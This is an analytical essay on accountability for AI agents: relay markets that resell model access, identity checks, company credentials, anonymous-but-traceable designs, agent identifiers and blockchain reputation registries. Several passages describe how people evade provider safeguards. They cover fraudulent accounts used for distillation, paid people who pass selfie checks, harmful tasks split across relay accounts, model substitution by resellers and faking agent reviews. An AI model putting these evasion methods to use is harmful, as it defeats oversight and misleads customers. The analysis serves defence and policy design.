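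The ownership rule addressed companies from restricted regions that were getting access through subsidiaries in other countries, as Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains. RTÉ reported that the rule covers direct and indirect ownership, so adding another holding company should not avoid it. But the rule works only if customers give their real names, and a relay's accounts are under other names.

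Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, two months before the ID check, showed how large the relays had become. Distillation means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic said that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had done this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so many of the accounts may have looked unremarkable on their own. One relay network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place.

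Anthropic identified who was behind the requests by comparing internet addresses, payment methods and the technical details attached to requests, and it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers. Tracing through a relay is therefore possible, at least when a customer sends the same kind of request tens of thousands of times and other companies share what they have seen. Someone who sends a single dangerous request leaves much less evidence. Anthropic's investigation also met only the first of the three tests of accountability. Anthropic could name the companies but had no obvious way to make them explain themselves, and its own sanction was to close accounts that they could replace.

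Qian thinks Anthropic and the White House, which issued a similar warning in April 2026, misread the relay trade as something a few Chinese AI companies designed for distillation. She is right that the market is much broader. But Anthropic also reported that the companies used commercial services with other customers, so her view and Anthropic's conflict less than she suggests.

The effect of the ID check is unclear. Anthropic applies it only to some users, for example when an account is flagged, and Qian says she uses Claude in mainland China without having triggered it. She reports that relays still sold tokens at about 10% of the official price after the check began, and Okta found prices of 5–15% in July. Prices would probably have risen if verified accounts had become scarce, but a few months is a short test of a selective check. Some resellers may also never encounter it, since a check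 by one seller does little if another offers the same model without it. Poison Claude's free credits come from Amazon, which sells access to Claude through its own cloud service, and Anthropic says relay networks spread their traffic across such services.

The check may also change who supplies the accounts. Software can open accounts in bulk when a phone number is enough, but a live selfie requires a real face or a convincing fake. According to Qian, recruiters travel to poorer countries in Africa and Latin America to find people who will take the check in person, much as buyers of World ID registrations did. Her evidence comes from informal conversations and desk research, so it doesn't show how common this is. If it becomes common, the market will move from invented account holders to consenting ones, whom the delivery companies found much harder to stop. Even after the account is gone,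 someone can reuse the recruits' faces and documents to open fraudulent bank accounts, and the recruits may be held responsible.

### What a relay hides from each side

When a request arrives through a relay, the supplier sees the relay's internet address and the name on the account, but not the customer. Suppose Dan runs an agent through a relay that uses Mara's account with a model supplier. If the agent helps him break into a bank, the supplier's log leads to Mara, who may never have heard of Dan or the bank. Unlike in the lease of her trading agent, she cannot name him. The relay's operator might know which customer sent the request, but Okta found that many services of this kind accept cryptocurrency and don't ask for personal details.

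The operators are hard to find too. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 services that resell access to AI models, which they call shadow APIs. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of them, and only one service had a valid company registration in China. Four had closed by the time the researchers finished the paper. Once a service closes, there may be nobody left who can say which customer used which account.

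Sanctions also fail to reach the user behind a request. If the supplier bans Mara's account, the relay sends Dan's next request through another one. Qian points out that safety measures based on monitoring and suspending accounts assume that an account belongs to an identifiable user. Someone could split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces and spread them across a relay's accounts, so that no single account shows the whole task. A legitimate user may also come under suspicion if their requests go through an account that a stranger has already used for something harmful.

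The customer receives text with a model's name attached and has to trust the relay that the name is correct. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) explains why this is hard to check. The customer has access only to the answers, not to the model or the computers that run it. A dishonest seller could use a cheaper model for a random share of requests, or recognise a well-known test and use the genuine model to answer it.

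Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, tried to check anyway. They found the 17 services through code that accompanied research papers, and traced their use to 187 papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. They then tested eight models on each of three popular services and compared the 24 combinations with the official versions. The services are probably better known than most, so the results may not apply to the rest of the market.

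Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% on MedQA, a set of questions from American medical licensing exams, when accessed through the official service. It averaged about 37% through the three resellers. The gap on a legal reasoning test was also more than 40 percentage points.

The researchers next used a method called fingerprinting, which compares a model's answers to carefully chosen questions with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 combinations failed. On two of the services, the model sold as GPT-5 answered most like GLM-4-9B, a small model that anyone can download, and one of those services charged the full official price for GPT-5. In a trial on models that the researchers ran themselves, the method wrongly flagged an honest service 3% of the time and missed a substitution 5% of the time. Error rates that low could not plausibly explain eleven failures. Still, a match is not proof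 of which model a service ran, and it doesn't show that the operator meant to deceive anyone, since a relay may itself have bought access from a dishonest supplier.

Gemini-2.5-flash passed the fingerprint test at all three services, so its medical result is weak evidence that relays swap models, though Qian cites it as such. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services supplied the real model with its reasoning reduced or switched off, which would save money. If so, a customer could confirm the model's identity and still get something much worse than they paid for. Paying more may not help, since the researchers found no link between a service's price and its loss of accuracy, although 24 combinations are too few to rule one out.

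When a relay substitutes one model for another, it affects explanation, the second test of accountability, as well as quality. If Mara runs her trading agent through a relay and it makes a disastrous trade, she may tell the regulator in good faith that a particular model made the decision. The regulator could examine that model and learn nothing about the trade, because a different model answered. The model supplier can't help, because it may never have received the request, and if it did, the request would be under a stranger's account. The agent also acts on whatever text the relay returns, so in principle a relay operator could alter an answer to make the agent buy different shares. Mara's log would record the order but not who had changed it.

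A business can pass on requests without causing these problems. OpenRouter, for example, offers many companies' models through one service, under agreements with those companies, and discloses where it sends requests. Zhang and colleagues excluded such services from their audit because a customer can find out which company runs the service and which supplier receives the request. An intermediary that operates openly could keep a record linking each customer to each request, and give it to the supplier or a court when something goes wrong. The operator of a relay built on borrowed accounts has good reason not to keep such a record, because it would show the supplier which accounts to close.

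## Checking who the responsible person or company is

An identity check helps only if the service checks the right party, and several parties may be involved in what an agent does. Mara gives her trading agent its goals. A software company may have built the agent and run it for her. A model company supplies the language model, and the trading service carries out the agent's orders. If the agent manipulates a share price, an investigator could reasonably start with any of the four.

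### Choosing the responsible party

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that responsibility for AI harms is spread across model developers, application builders, deployers and users. If the rules don't settle who must answer for a harm first, each can blame another. The table compares the four groups by what they could have prevented, whether an investigator can find them and whether they can pay.

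| Party | Harm it can prevent | Can an investigator find it? | Can it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Bad instructions, loose limits, lending the agent to a stranger | Only if someone has checked the user's identity | Often not |
| Company that deploys the agent | Unsuitable tools, unsafe default settings, missing records | Usually, if it is a registered business | It varies, and a shell company may own nothing |
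| Platform where the agent acts | Suspicious actions on its own service | Yes | Usually |
| Model provider | Faults in the model, and dangerous requests it can recognise, unless the agent runs a downloaded model | Usually | Usually |

Mara is the least able to pay, but only she can fully explain what she asked the agent to do. She also decides whether Dan gets the key. The main objection to holding her responsible is that she may not have foreseen the harm. Negligence in UK law depends on harm being foreseeable, and an agent may make hundreds of decisions after a single prompt (*The AI Criminal Mastermind*, 2026). According to the paper, this defence is likely to weaken as people learn what agents tend to get wrong.

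The deploying company chooses the agent's tools and default limits. GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) says that an organisation remains responsible when it uses an agent. (GLEIF, the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation, runs a worldwide system of company identifiers.) The paper also cites lawyers who expect terms of service to shift as much responsibility as possible to end users. A contract may therefore name as responsible the party with the least bargaining power instead of the one that could have prevented the harm.

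Platforms matter most when agents influence each other. *Operational Agency* (2026) considers platforms where thousands of agents interact and learn strategies from one another, so no single principal's choices explain what an agent did. It argues that a platform operator who allows unmoderated interaction has made a safety decision and may owe a duty of care for it.

Developers are attractive targets for lawsuits because they have money and are easy to find. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes two legal routes: product liability for a defective design, and unjust enrichment, under which a court could take profits made at other people's expense. There is also an economic argument for giving the agent's supplier some duties. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which users have an unconditional right to let agents operate their accounts. In the model, the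 supplier spends too little on safety because the platform and strangers bear some of the harm. But a model provider can't tell whether Mara was allowed to trade or whether the order was Dan's idea.

The most workable choice is to treat whoever directs the agent and stands to gain from it as the principal. The principal is Mara when she trades for herself, her employer when she trades for the firm, and a shop when its own agent deals with customers. The other parties should still be responsible for what they control. A service that identified only the model provider would never learn who had sent the order, even though it would always have someone to sue.

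### Documents and a selfie

To check an individual, a service usually starts by asking for a photograph of an identity document. It looks for signs of forgery and, where it can, compares the details with official records. The person then takes a selfie or a short video, and software compares their face with the photo on the document. A liveness test, such as asking the person to turn their head, is meant to rule out a printed photo or a recording.

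A determined impostor can attack several of these steps. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) warned that AI tools could already produce a realistic selfie of a person holding a driving licence, and that criminals could buy photos of real people holding their passports. Some American services compare licence details with official records, but at the time they did not compare the photo, so genuine details with a false face might pass. AI-generated video has improved a great deal since then. A service that relies only on a remote selfie should assume that some of its verified customers are fake. The relay trade's response to Anthropic's checks suggests that others will be real people paid to take part.

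### Company identity

When an agent works for a company, the service must establish that the company exists and that the person who set up the agent had the authority to do so. The service can confirm that the company exists by checking its Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a 20-character code linked to a public record of the organisation. More than 3.4 million entities have an LEI, according to *When AI agents transact, who stands behind them?* (2026) by Kech, chief executive of the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF).

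Anyone can copy a public code, so GLEIF also created the verifiable LEI, or vLEI, a digitally signed credential that only the company's representatives should be able to use. GLEIF's *Legal Entity vLEI Credential Framework* (2026) sets out how a company gets one:

1. The company hires an issuer that GLEIF has approved. The issuer checks the identity of the company's main representative and confirms that this person may sign for the company.
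2. The representative appoints the people who will control the credential, preferably at least three. If there are two or more, at least two must sign.
3. The issuer checks each person's identity, either to a level that NIST defines or through an accepted national scheme such as India's Aadhaar.
4. Each person joins a live video call, with no filters or avatars. The issuer's employee sends a message unique to that call, and each person signs it with their own private key. This connects the face on the screen to the key.
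5. Two of the issuer's employees sign the credential, the company's representatives sign to accept it, and GLEIF adds it to the company's public record.

Requiring two people on each side makes it harder for one corrupt employee to issue or accept a false credential. A company with only one authorised signatory lacks that protection on its own side. GLEIF also monitors the issuers' logs for credentials they failed to report. If GLEIF withdraws an issuer's approval, every company credential from that issuer becomes invalid within 90 days.

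GLEIF has proposed extending this chain to agents. A finance chief whose credential proves their role would issue a credential to the company's payment agent, and a payment provider could follow the chain from the agent to the finance chief to the company. Kech says a hardware key can prove which device an agent runs on, but not that the agent represents a licensed importer in Rotterdam. GLEIF has not yet defined the format of the agent's credential, and payment providers lack a standard way to check it. The company credential is further along. Biometric Update's *GLEIF, BIS test vLEI as trust layer for cross-border open finance* describes a trial with the Bank for International Settlements that aimed to spare businesses from proving their identity repeatedly.

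GLEIF states that a valid vLEI does not show that a company is honest, safe to do business with or obeying the law. The company does accept liability if its representatives misuse the credential, so an injured party has a specific organisation to pursue, though that organisation may be unable to pay.

### One real person, without a name

Some services only need to know that a real person is behind an agent and that they can keep that person out after bad behaviour. Personhood credentials, the type that some World ID holders sold, are designed for this. Adler and colleagues require that an issuer give each person at most one credential, and that nobody be able to link the person's activity on different services, even if the issuer and the services pool their records.

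To enrol, Mara shows the issuer something hard to obtain twice, such as a passport or a tax number. The issuer checks that it hasn't already given her a credential and stores as little about her as possible. When she joins a marketplace, her device sends a zero-knowledge proof, which cryptographically proves that she holds a valid credential nobody has yet used there, without revealing anything else. She has a pseudonym that works only on that marketplace. The marketplace can tell if she tries to join again with the same credential.

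She can then vouch for an agent without giving her name. If the agent cheats buyers and she doesn't put things right, the marketplace can suspend her, and she can't vouch for another agent there until the suspension ends. The marketplace could also see when several agents have the same principal. This would expose a buyer who sends a group of agents to make low offers so that the seller accepts a slightly better but still poor one.

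This arrangement meets the third test of accountability in a limited way and largely skips the first. The marketplace can sanction Mara, but a cheated buyer can't sue her, because nobody there knows who she is. Adler and colleagues acknowledge this. They also favour several issuers, so that no single institution can shut people out. That means a suspended person could return a few times with credentials from other issuers. Suspension may be enough on a site for second-hand furniture, but it would be far too weak for a trading service, where one manipulated trade could earn more than the account is worth.

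### Splitting the link between agent and person

A court sometimes needs to know who is behind an agent, even when the marketplace doesn't. A Chinese system tries to keep that person anonymous in the marketplace but identifiable to a court by dividing the link between agent and person across two government bodies. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, published in July 2026, calls this "split-knowledge binding". The system's architect and staff of institutions involved in running it helped write the paper. According to the paper, the system was built and due to launch publicly in the third quarter of 2026, so the paper describes a design and contains no results from its use.

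If Mara lived in China, she would first prove her identity, partly through a face check, to a service run by the Ministry of Public Security, which is in charge of the police. The ministry would send a reference number and confirmation that she is a real person, but not her name, to the State Information Center, a body under the economic planning agency. The center would then register her agent's public key under that number.

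| Who | What they hold | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | The reference number and Mara's name | Any record of her agents |
| State Information Center | The reference number and Mara's agents | Her name |
| A service the agent uses | Proof that the agent has a verified principal, and a record of its calls | The reference number and her name |

To find Mara, a legal authority must order the center to hand over the reference number for her agent, then order the ministry to match that number to a person. Only the authority ever holds both pieces of information, so a hacker or corrupt official at either body alone couldn't connect the agent to Mara. Companies go through a similar process with a business registry in place of the ministry, although secrecy matters less for them because company registrations are largely public.

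The split gives limited protection. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* acknowledges that both bodies belong to one state and that no technical barrier stops them from obeying an improper order. The person is not told of a trace. Each body may log its own step, but nobody can combine the two logs to audit a complete trace, because the auditor would then also hold both halves. The paper accepts that a cryptographic version, in which several parties must each contribute part of a key before anyone can learn the name, would resist abuse better. But it says that such a system would be difficult to run nationally, and that the state would in practice appoint the parties anyway.

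If an agent defrauds someone, the victim cannot find out who is behind it and must persuade the authorities to start a trace. The center can also see all of one person's agents under a single number, so it holds a detailed profile of that person, missing only their name.

### Principals who control nothing

A nominee is a person or company that lends its name to someone else's activity. Dan could pay a stranger to register as the agent's principal, or to become the sole director of a new company that owns it. The stranger would pass every check described so far, because the passport is real, the face matches, and a director can join a video call and sign whatever message the issuer sends.

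*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* expects a market in people recruited to vouch for AI agents. The Chinese system checks each person's identity only once, so one person could vouch for any number of agents.

Company records help only partly. Companies with an LEI report the parent companies whose accounts include them, but GLEIF's *Level 2 Data* lists exceptions, including having no parent company, having a parent without an LEI, and opting out for exceptional reasons. If Dan owned a shell company personally, it could truthfully report that it had no parent. Open Ownership's *Mapping Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation data* notes that this data does not identify the people at the end of an ownership chain.

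Beneficial-ownership rules try to fill that gap by making companies disclose the people who really own or control them. Britain has required this since 2016 and publishes the names. But for years its registrar accepted most entries without checking them, and Britain began requiring directors and controlling owners to verify their identities only in November 2025. Other jurisdictions have scaled back disclosure. The European Union's highest court struck down general public access to ownership registers in 2022 on privacy grounds, and in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from a reporting rule that had been in force for little more than a year.

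These rules have made ownership easier to investigate, and they let prosecutors charge someone for a false declaration even when they can't prove the underlying crime. There is much less evidence that they have reduced the use of nominees. Verifying an owner's identity stops people from inventing names, but it doesn't catch a paid nominee, who is a real person. To find Dan, a service would have to ask about control: who put up the money, who receives the profits and who can replace the director. His name might be in the bank records even if it isn't in the company's.

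### Privacy and exclusion

The case for identification rests mainly on what happens after an agent causes harm. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* argues that monitoring, reputation and preventive controls are useful, but that none of them gives an injured person someone to sue. In the December essay *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, digital identity specialist Flanagan (2026) agrees that liability is perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents, but argues that other purposes need different information and some need no identity at all. A service can often check that an agent has permission to act without learning who gave that permission.

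Flanagan worries mainly that agents reveal more than web browsing does. A record of visits to airline websites suggests that someone is planning a trip. Instructions to an agent might show that the traveller has a medical condition, can't spend much and is going to a job interview they need to keep secret from their employer. If different services can connect an agent's activities to each other and to its principal, they could build a profile of that person's intentions.

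The danger is greater if an agent's ID is also meant to certify that the agent is safe. The issuer would have to inspect the agent's instructions and stored knowledge as well as its model. A personal assistant's instructions and stored knowledge could include details of its owner's illnesses, travel plans and relationships. Governments would have an interest in running such a registry, and much of the world's population lives under governments that courts do little to restrain. One remedy is to require IDs only for the agents of businesses and public bodies, and to hold individuals responsible through ordinary user accounts whose details can be disclosed only under a court order.

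That proposal is sensible in that companies have more power than individuals and less claim to privacy. But it would be hard to apply to Mara, whose personal agent can break the same market rules as a bank's, or to Dan, who could run a business through a dozen "personal" agents. The objection is also much stronger against certifying that an agent is safe than against recording who its principal is. The trading service can establish that Mara is responsible without reading her agent's instructions.

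Identity checks can also exclude people who lack the required documents. Adler and colleagues cite estimates that about 850 million people have no official identity document and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. Refugees may struggle to obtain or keep a credential, and a hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents. People who cannot pass a check have a reason to rent an account from someone who can, so a strict check may encourage some of the account rental it is meant to prevent.

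Making the check voluntary protects anonymity less than it seems to. Adler and colleagues expect principals with nothing to hide to verify their agents, which would make the remaining agents look suspicious. They present this as a benefit because it would work without compulsion, but it could in effect compel people who have a good reason to stay anonymous.

One reply is to let people act under pseudonyms that can be linked to their real names only through due process. The Chinese system does this with two state bodies. SpruceID's *Who Sent This Agent?* instead proposes "identity trusts", which are regulated intermediaries such as banks. They would know which person is behind an agent and disclose the name only under defined legal conditions. SpruceID has a commercial interest in the idea because it sells digital identity systems. Its version keeps the records outside the government, but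 each trust would hold the whole link between agent and person, so a single breach could expose all of that trust's customers. Neither design protects anyone from a court that approves every request. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* accepts this and concludes that nobody should deploy such a system where courts do not credibly restrain the authorities. It takes no position on whether China meets that condition.

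The other reply is to make the check stricter when the stakes are higher. SpruceID suggests that an agent buying a regulated financial product may need to be strongly linked to its principal, while one researching a topic on public websites may have no reason to reveal who sent it. A personhood credential could suit cases in between, such as a marketplace for cheap goods, and a pseudonym that a court can unmask could suit larger purchases. Mara's agent could then read company reports anonymously and identify its principal only when it placed an order.

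Services would have to judge the stakes by more than the size of each action, because Dan could split a large fraud into hundreds of purchases, each too small for anyone to ask for a name. A personhood credential would let a single marketplace count the purchases he made there. But the credential also prevents services from linking their records, so if Dan spread the purchases across many marketplaces, they could not add them up.

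## Giving an agent an identity and registering it

Once the trading service knows who Mara is, it needs to connect her to a particular agent. It can give the agent an identifier, such as a registration number, and record Mara as its principal. But an agent combines a language model that thousands of other agents also use, a program that runs the model, settings, stored memories and keys. Mara can replace any of these and keep the rest, so the service must decide which of them the number refers to.

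### What an identifier identifies

Much of the work on agent identity builds on a proposal by Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024). *IDs for AI Systems* proposes an identifier that comes with information such as safety certificates, past incidents and the name of the company running the system, much as a tail number identifies a particular plane and leads to its maintenance record. If Mara's agent started flooding websites with faulty requests, each site could report the same ID to the company running the agent, which could shut it down. A site that only cancelled the agent's API key would stop it on that site alone.

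The proposed identifier is assigned to an instance, which is roughly one user's continuing session with an AI system. Sessions are identified separately because two sessions with the same model can behave very differently if their users gave different instructions or an attacker hijacked one of them. The identifier has one part for the system and another for the instance. A new chat gets a new instance number, while a saved session keeps its number when the user reopens it, since its past incidents still matter. If the user goes back and continues a session in two directions, each branch gets its own ID with a link to the original. Replacing the model or training it further changes the system part.

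The links matter most when agents create other agents. Suppose an agent sets up several others on different companies' systems and directs them to make scam calls. Investigators could follow the links from each caller to the first agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that police could probably find the user through internet addresses anyway, so the IDs might only save time. A user can also break a link by copying the text of one session into another.

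Other designs attach the identifier to something else. The table compares five possibilities.

| What the identifier names | After an update | After someone copies the agent | After a sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Changes with each new version | All copies share it, as do unrelated agents using the same model | Stays the same |
| A running instance | The system part changes if the model does | A branch gets a new ID with a link to the old one | Stays the same if the buyer continues the session |
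| The exact program and settings | Changes with any edit | Identical copies share it | Stays the same until the buyer edits something |
| A key | Stays the same | Every copy holding the key shares it | Stays the same until someone replaces the key |
| An account | Stays the same | All copies using the account share it | Stays the same unless someone tells the service |

A change in who controls an agent does not by itself change any of these identifiers. A register meant to show who is responsible for an agent must therefore record the principal separately and include a way to detect when the principal changes.

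An ID system must also stop people from attaching a genuine ID to the wrong agent. An attacker could alter an ID on its way to a service, invent one, or copy a real one and present it with a different agent. Encrypted connections and digital signatures deal with the first two attacks. Copying is harder to stop, because the issuer's signature is still valid on a copied ID. If services trusted IDs that were easy to copy, they might blame innocent people, so Chan and colleagues advise investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive evidence. They also acknowledge that an owner could lend an ID, although some owners might hesitate for fear of damaging the ID's reputation.

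In 2026 an international group of researchers, AI companies and government institutes set out a principle of traceable identity, under which an agent should have a unique identifier that others can verify and credentials that are narrow in scope, expire, and cannot be transferred by the agent. These measures are meant to let a service check whom it is dealing with, attribute actions afterwards and intervene when something goes wrong. The ban on transfer should prevent an agent from giving its credential away, for example because an attacker tricked it, but it places no restriction on Mara.

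Identifying an agent also does not necessarily identify its principal. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs the web requests it sends, so a website can tell a genuine request from an impostor's. The signature shows that the request came from OpenAI's product, but not which customer asked for it.

### Tying an action to a person

*Binding Agent ID*, the December 2025 proposal that criticised authentication by key alone, tries to connect the program, its owner and each action. It uses a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain together so that nobody can quietly rewrite it. Mara would register her agent as follows:

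1. An approved institution checks that Mara is a real person. She then uses a zero-knowledge proof to open a user record on the blockchain, which contains her public key but not her name.
2. Her device scans her face and turns it into a template, a list of numbers describing her features, which it stores in the agent's settings.
3. She generates the agent's ID from a name, her user number, and hashes of its program and settings. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file produces a different code.
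4. She signs the registration with her private key. A program on the blockchain checks the signature and records her as the agent's owner.
5. When she gives the agent a task, its software writes a permission that states the task, its limits and an expiry date. Mara passes a face check, and the software signs the permission with her private key.

Mara's key therefore signs the registration and the permission but not each action. A chain of mathematical proofs connects the actions to her. The agent runs inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which produces a proof that a specific program ran correctly. The proof doesn't reveal the program's private data. The first proof shows that a face matched the template, and the second shows that the agent's settings match the registered hash. Each later step produces a proof that includes a check of the previous one, so nobody can remove a step or change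 the order.

A shop that receives an order from the agent checks the latest proof against the public registration. It then checks that Mara signed the permission, and that the permission covers this order and is still valid. If Dan stole the agent's key and used it with his own program, he could not produce the proof. The proofs also show which server supplied the language model's answers. If Mara bought access through a relay, the proofs should identify the relay's server instead of the model company's, but they could not show which model the relay used.

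These guarantees take a long time to prove. On a computer with an Apple M1 chip, the prototype took 15 seconds to prove the face match, 31 seconds for the settings and about 39 seconds for each step of the task. At that rate, proving a 100-step task would take more than an hour. Checking a proof took less than a tenth of a second. Better hardware would help, but for now the method suits an occasional large purchase much better than frequent trading.

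The link to Mara herself is the weakest part of the system, which is much better at showing which program acted than who was directing it. The proof covers only a comparison between two lists of numbers and doesn't establish that either list came from a live camera. Someone who obtained the template from the agent's settings might be able to pass by supplying it as both lists. If Mara is cooperating with Dan, she can look into the camera and then let him type the instructions.

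The register has functions for adding, updating and removing an agent, but not for transferring one. If Mara sold her agent, she would have to remove it and the buyer would have to register it again under their own identity. The old record would remain available for audits, and the buyer would start without a history.

### An identity that its owner can sell

A standard for the Ethereum blockchain takes the opposite approach by letting an owner sell an agent's identity along with the history attached to it. The first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) gave each agent a number, a web domain and a blockchain address, and mentioned transferable tokens only as a possible future direction. By the time the standard launched on Ethereum in January 2026, each agent's identity was a token of the kind people use to trade digital art.

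Under the standard published by Ethereum, whoever owns the token owns the agent and can transfer it. The token points to a registration file that lists the agent's name, what it does and how to reach it. A separate register collects customer feedback. A third register is meant to hold independent checks of agents' work, but nobody had launched it on the main networks by May 2026.

Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Identity Registry* (2026), a guide from a company that runs a search tool for these agents, describes what happens when an agent's token is sold. The token's owner can authorise a wallet with which the agent signs messages and receives payments. The register automatically removes that wallet when the token changes hands, so the seller's wallet can no longer act for the agent and the buyer must authorise a new one. Feedback stays with the token because the register files it under the agent's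 number instead of the owner's address. The buyer can rewrite the registration file.

Suppose Mara's research agent has 200 good reviews and she sells the token to Dan. He can point the registration file to different software, and the agent's number will still show the 200 reviews and their average score. A careful customer could find the transfer and the change of file in the blockchain's public history, but that history lists wallet addresses, not names.

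A change of control may also go unrecorded. Mara could skip the transfer and give Dan the private key to the wallet that owns the token. The register would then record no sale and would not erase the payment wallet. Under a proposed extension, Ethereum's *ERC-8217*, a lawful sale would also leave the original ownership record unchanged. The extension ties an agent to a second, "master" token, and whoever buys that token gains control of the agent. A customer would have to know about both tokens to notice the sale.

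### Who has registered, and who reviews them

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined all 173,473 agents registered under the standard on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
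| Rated agents left with no feedback once flagged reviews are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting one review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most registrations are therefore not working agents. On Ethereum, 53% have no registration file. On BNB Smart Chain, most have a valid file, but 49,187 agents, almost all on that network, share a single template describing a trading agent. The study's abstract calls the listed services live, but its detailed count covers services that agents declared, so the number that work may be even lower.

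To find Sybil reviewers, Xiong and colleagues traced who first funded each reviewer's wallet and grouped wallets with a common source. This method could flag some innocent people, such as customers who bought their first coins from the same exchange. But the reviewers' behaviour often supports the suspicion. On BNB Smart Chain, one source funded 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 reviews, nearly three-quarters of the network's total. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets that each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of those wallets then became inactive.

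The register forbids owners from reviewing their own agents, but an owner can evade this rule by opening another wallet. Reviewers do not have to show that they used the agent, and at least 98.7% of reviews on each network included no evidence of a payment or a completed task. Nobody checks the payments that reviewers claim, so these claims are weak evidence. On Base, flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of the reviews that claimed a payment, the same share as among reviews with no evidence.

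A single review can change an agent's score completely, because the register computes a simple average and accepts enormous numbers. If an agent has *n* ratings that average *m*, one new rating *v* changes the average to (*nm* + *v*)/(*n* + 1). An attacker can therefore set the average to *t* by submitting *v* = (*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, so one rating of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero.

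Capping ratings at 100 would stop that trick, but an attacker could still post several perfect scores. If an agent has *n* ratings, raising its average from *m* to *t* takes *n*(*t* − *m*)/(100 − *t*) perfect scores, rounded up. One is enough for the typical agent, while an agent with ten ratings that average 80 would need ten to reach 90, which would cost less than three cents on Base.

The standard's designers warned that a raw average of all reviewers' scores invites Sybil attacks, and they expected other services to work out which reviewers deserve trust. Xiong and colleagues found that these services did not yet exist. They recommend requiring evidence of a real transaction, using a median instead of an average, and limiting each principal's influence, however many wallets that principal opens.

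These findings make the sale of reputations look less urgent for now, since nobody needs to buy 200 good reviews when they can fake them for about $11 on Ethereum and less than a dollar on either of the other networks. But the problem will grow if the recommendations make reviews hard to fake, because a genuine history will then be worth buying. How much a buyer will pay depends on what they can gain before customers notice the change.

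There is little evidence yet of how often agents change hands. Xiong and colleagues collected every transfer but report only particular cases, without an overall total or sale prices. An account associated with the platform Nookplot transferred 6,909 of its 6,975 tokens, each to a different address. Another platform, Execution Market, transferred 125 of its 194 tokens to 40 addresses. Both appear to have been registering agents and then distributing them to users, so treating every transfer as a suspicious sale would raise thousands of false alarms.

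### Whether to allow transfers

One proposed fix is to make the tokens impossible to transfer, or "soulbound". *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposed addition to the Ethereum standard, would block every transfer so that nobody could buy a reputation they had not earned. RNWY, another project, keeps the ordinary token and adds an optional soulbound one. A financial service could require both, while a service with less at stake could accept the ordinary token alone.

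RNWY's second token proves only that it is still in the same wallet. RNWY presents it as proof that an agent's identity has not changed hands, but the wallet's owner could give someone else the private key, or keep the key and rent out its use, without moving the token.

A ban would also obstruct honest transfers. Quicknode explains that the standard's tokens are transferable because a team may hand an agent to another team, or a company may acquire agents by buying another company. Suppose Mara builds a bookkeeping agent, wins 300 clients and sells the business. Her clients may want to keep using the same agent, and its record is useful to them if the buyer keeps the software and the staff. If the buyer has to start with an empty record, he and Mara have a reason to transfer the private key quietly instead, and the register will no longer show who is responsible.

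Some business sales don't require transferring the agent's token. If a company is the agent's registered principal and its shareholders sell their shares, the company remains the principal and the token can stay where it is, but the people directing the agent may all be different. Neither a soulbound token nor an ordinary one would reveal this change.

How much of an agent's history should follow it after a sale depends on what the reviews measured. A plane's maintenance record should stay with the plane because it describes that machine's wear and repairs. A review of an agent reflects both its software and the judgement of whoever directs it, and a sale can change one or both. It seems better to allow transfers than to ban them and have them happen in secret, provided customers can see which part of the record the new principal earned.

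### What to record when the owner changes

A blockchain register that notes only the old and new wallet addresses leaves out most of what an investigator or customer would need. A useful entry would include:

- The outgoing and incoming principals, with a reference to the identity check each one passed. The register could keep the names sealed until a court asks for them.
- The exact time of the handover, so that an investigator can tell which of them was responsible for each logged action.
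- The reason for the change, such as a sale, a company takeover, a move between departments or a platform's delivery of a new agent to its user.
- The keys and permissions that the parties cancelled and the new ones they issued.
- The model, program and settings before and after the sale, in the form of hashes if the details are confidential.
- The point in the feedback where the new principal took over, with a separate score for each side of it.
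- Any unresolved complaints and unfinished orders, and who has agreed to deal with them.

Erasing an agent's payment wallet doesn't cancel all its old permissions. Mara's agent may also hold keys from a model company, a bank and a trading service. The register controls none of these, so she should have to confirm that she has cancelled them. In a forum discussion of *ERC-8004*, developers have proposed another standard, ERC-8226, which lets a verified principal give an agent authority with a time limit and a spending cap. That authority should end when the agent is sold, because the person who granted it no longer directs the agent.

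Both parties should sign the entry, and the agent should not act for the buyer until the buyer has passed the same identity check as the seller. The buyer can complete the check before the handover date, so that Mara's 300 bookkeeping clients do not lose their service. If the principal is a company, it should also be asked to update the register when control of the company changes, even though the agent's token has not moved.

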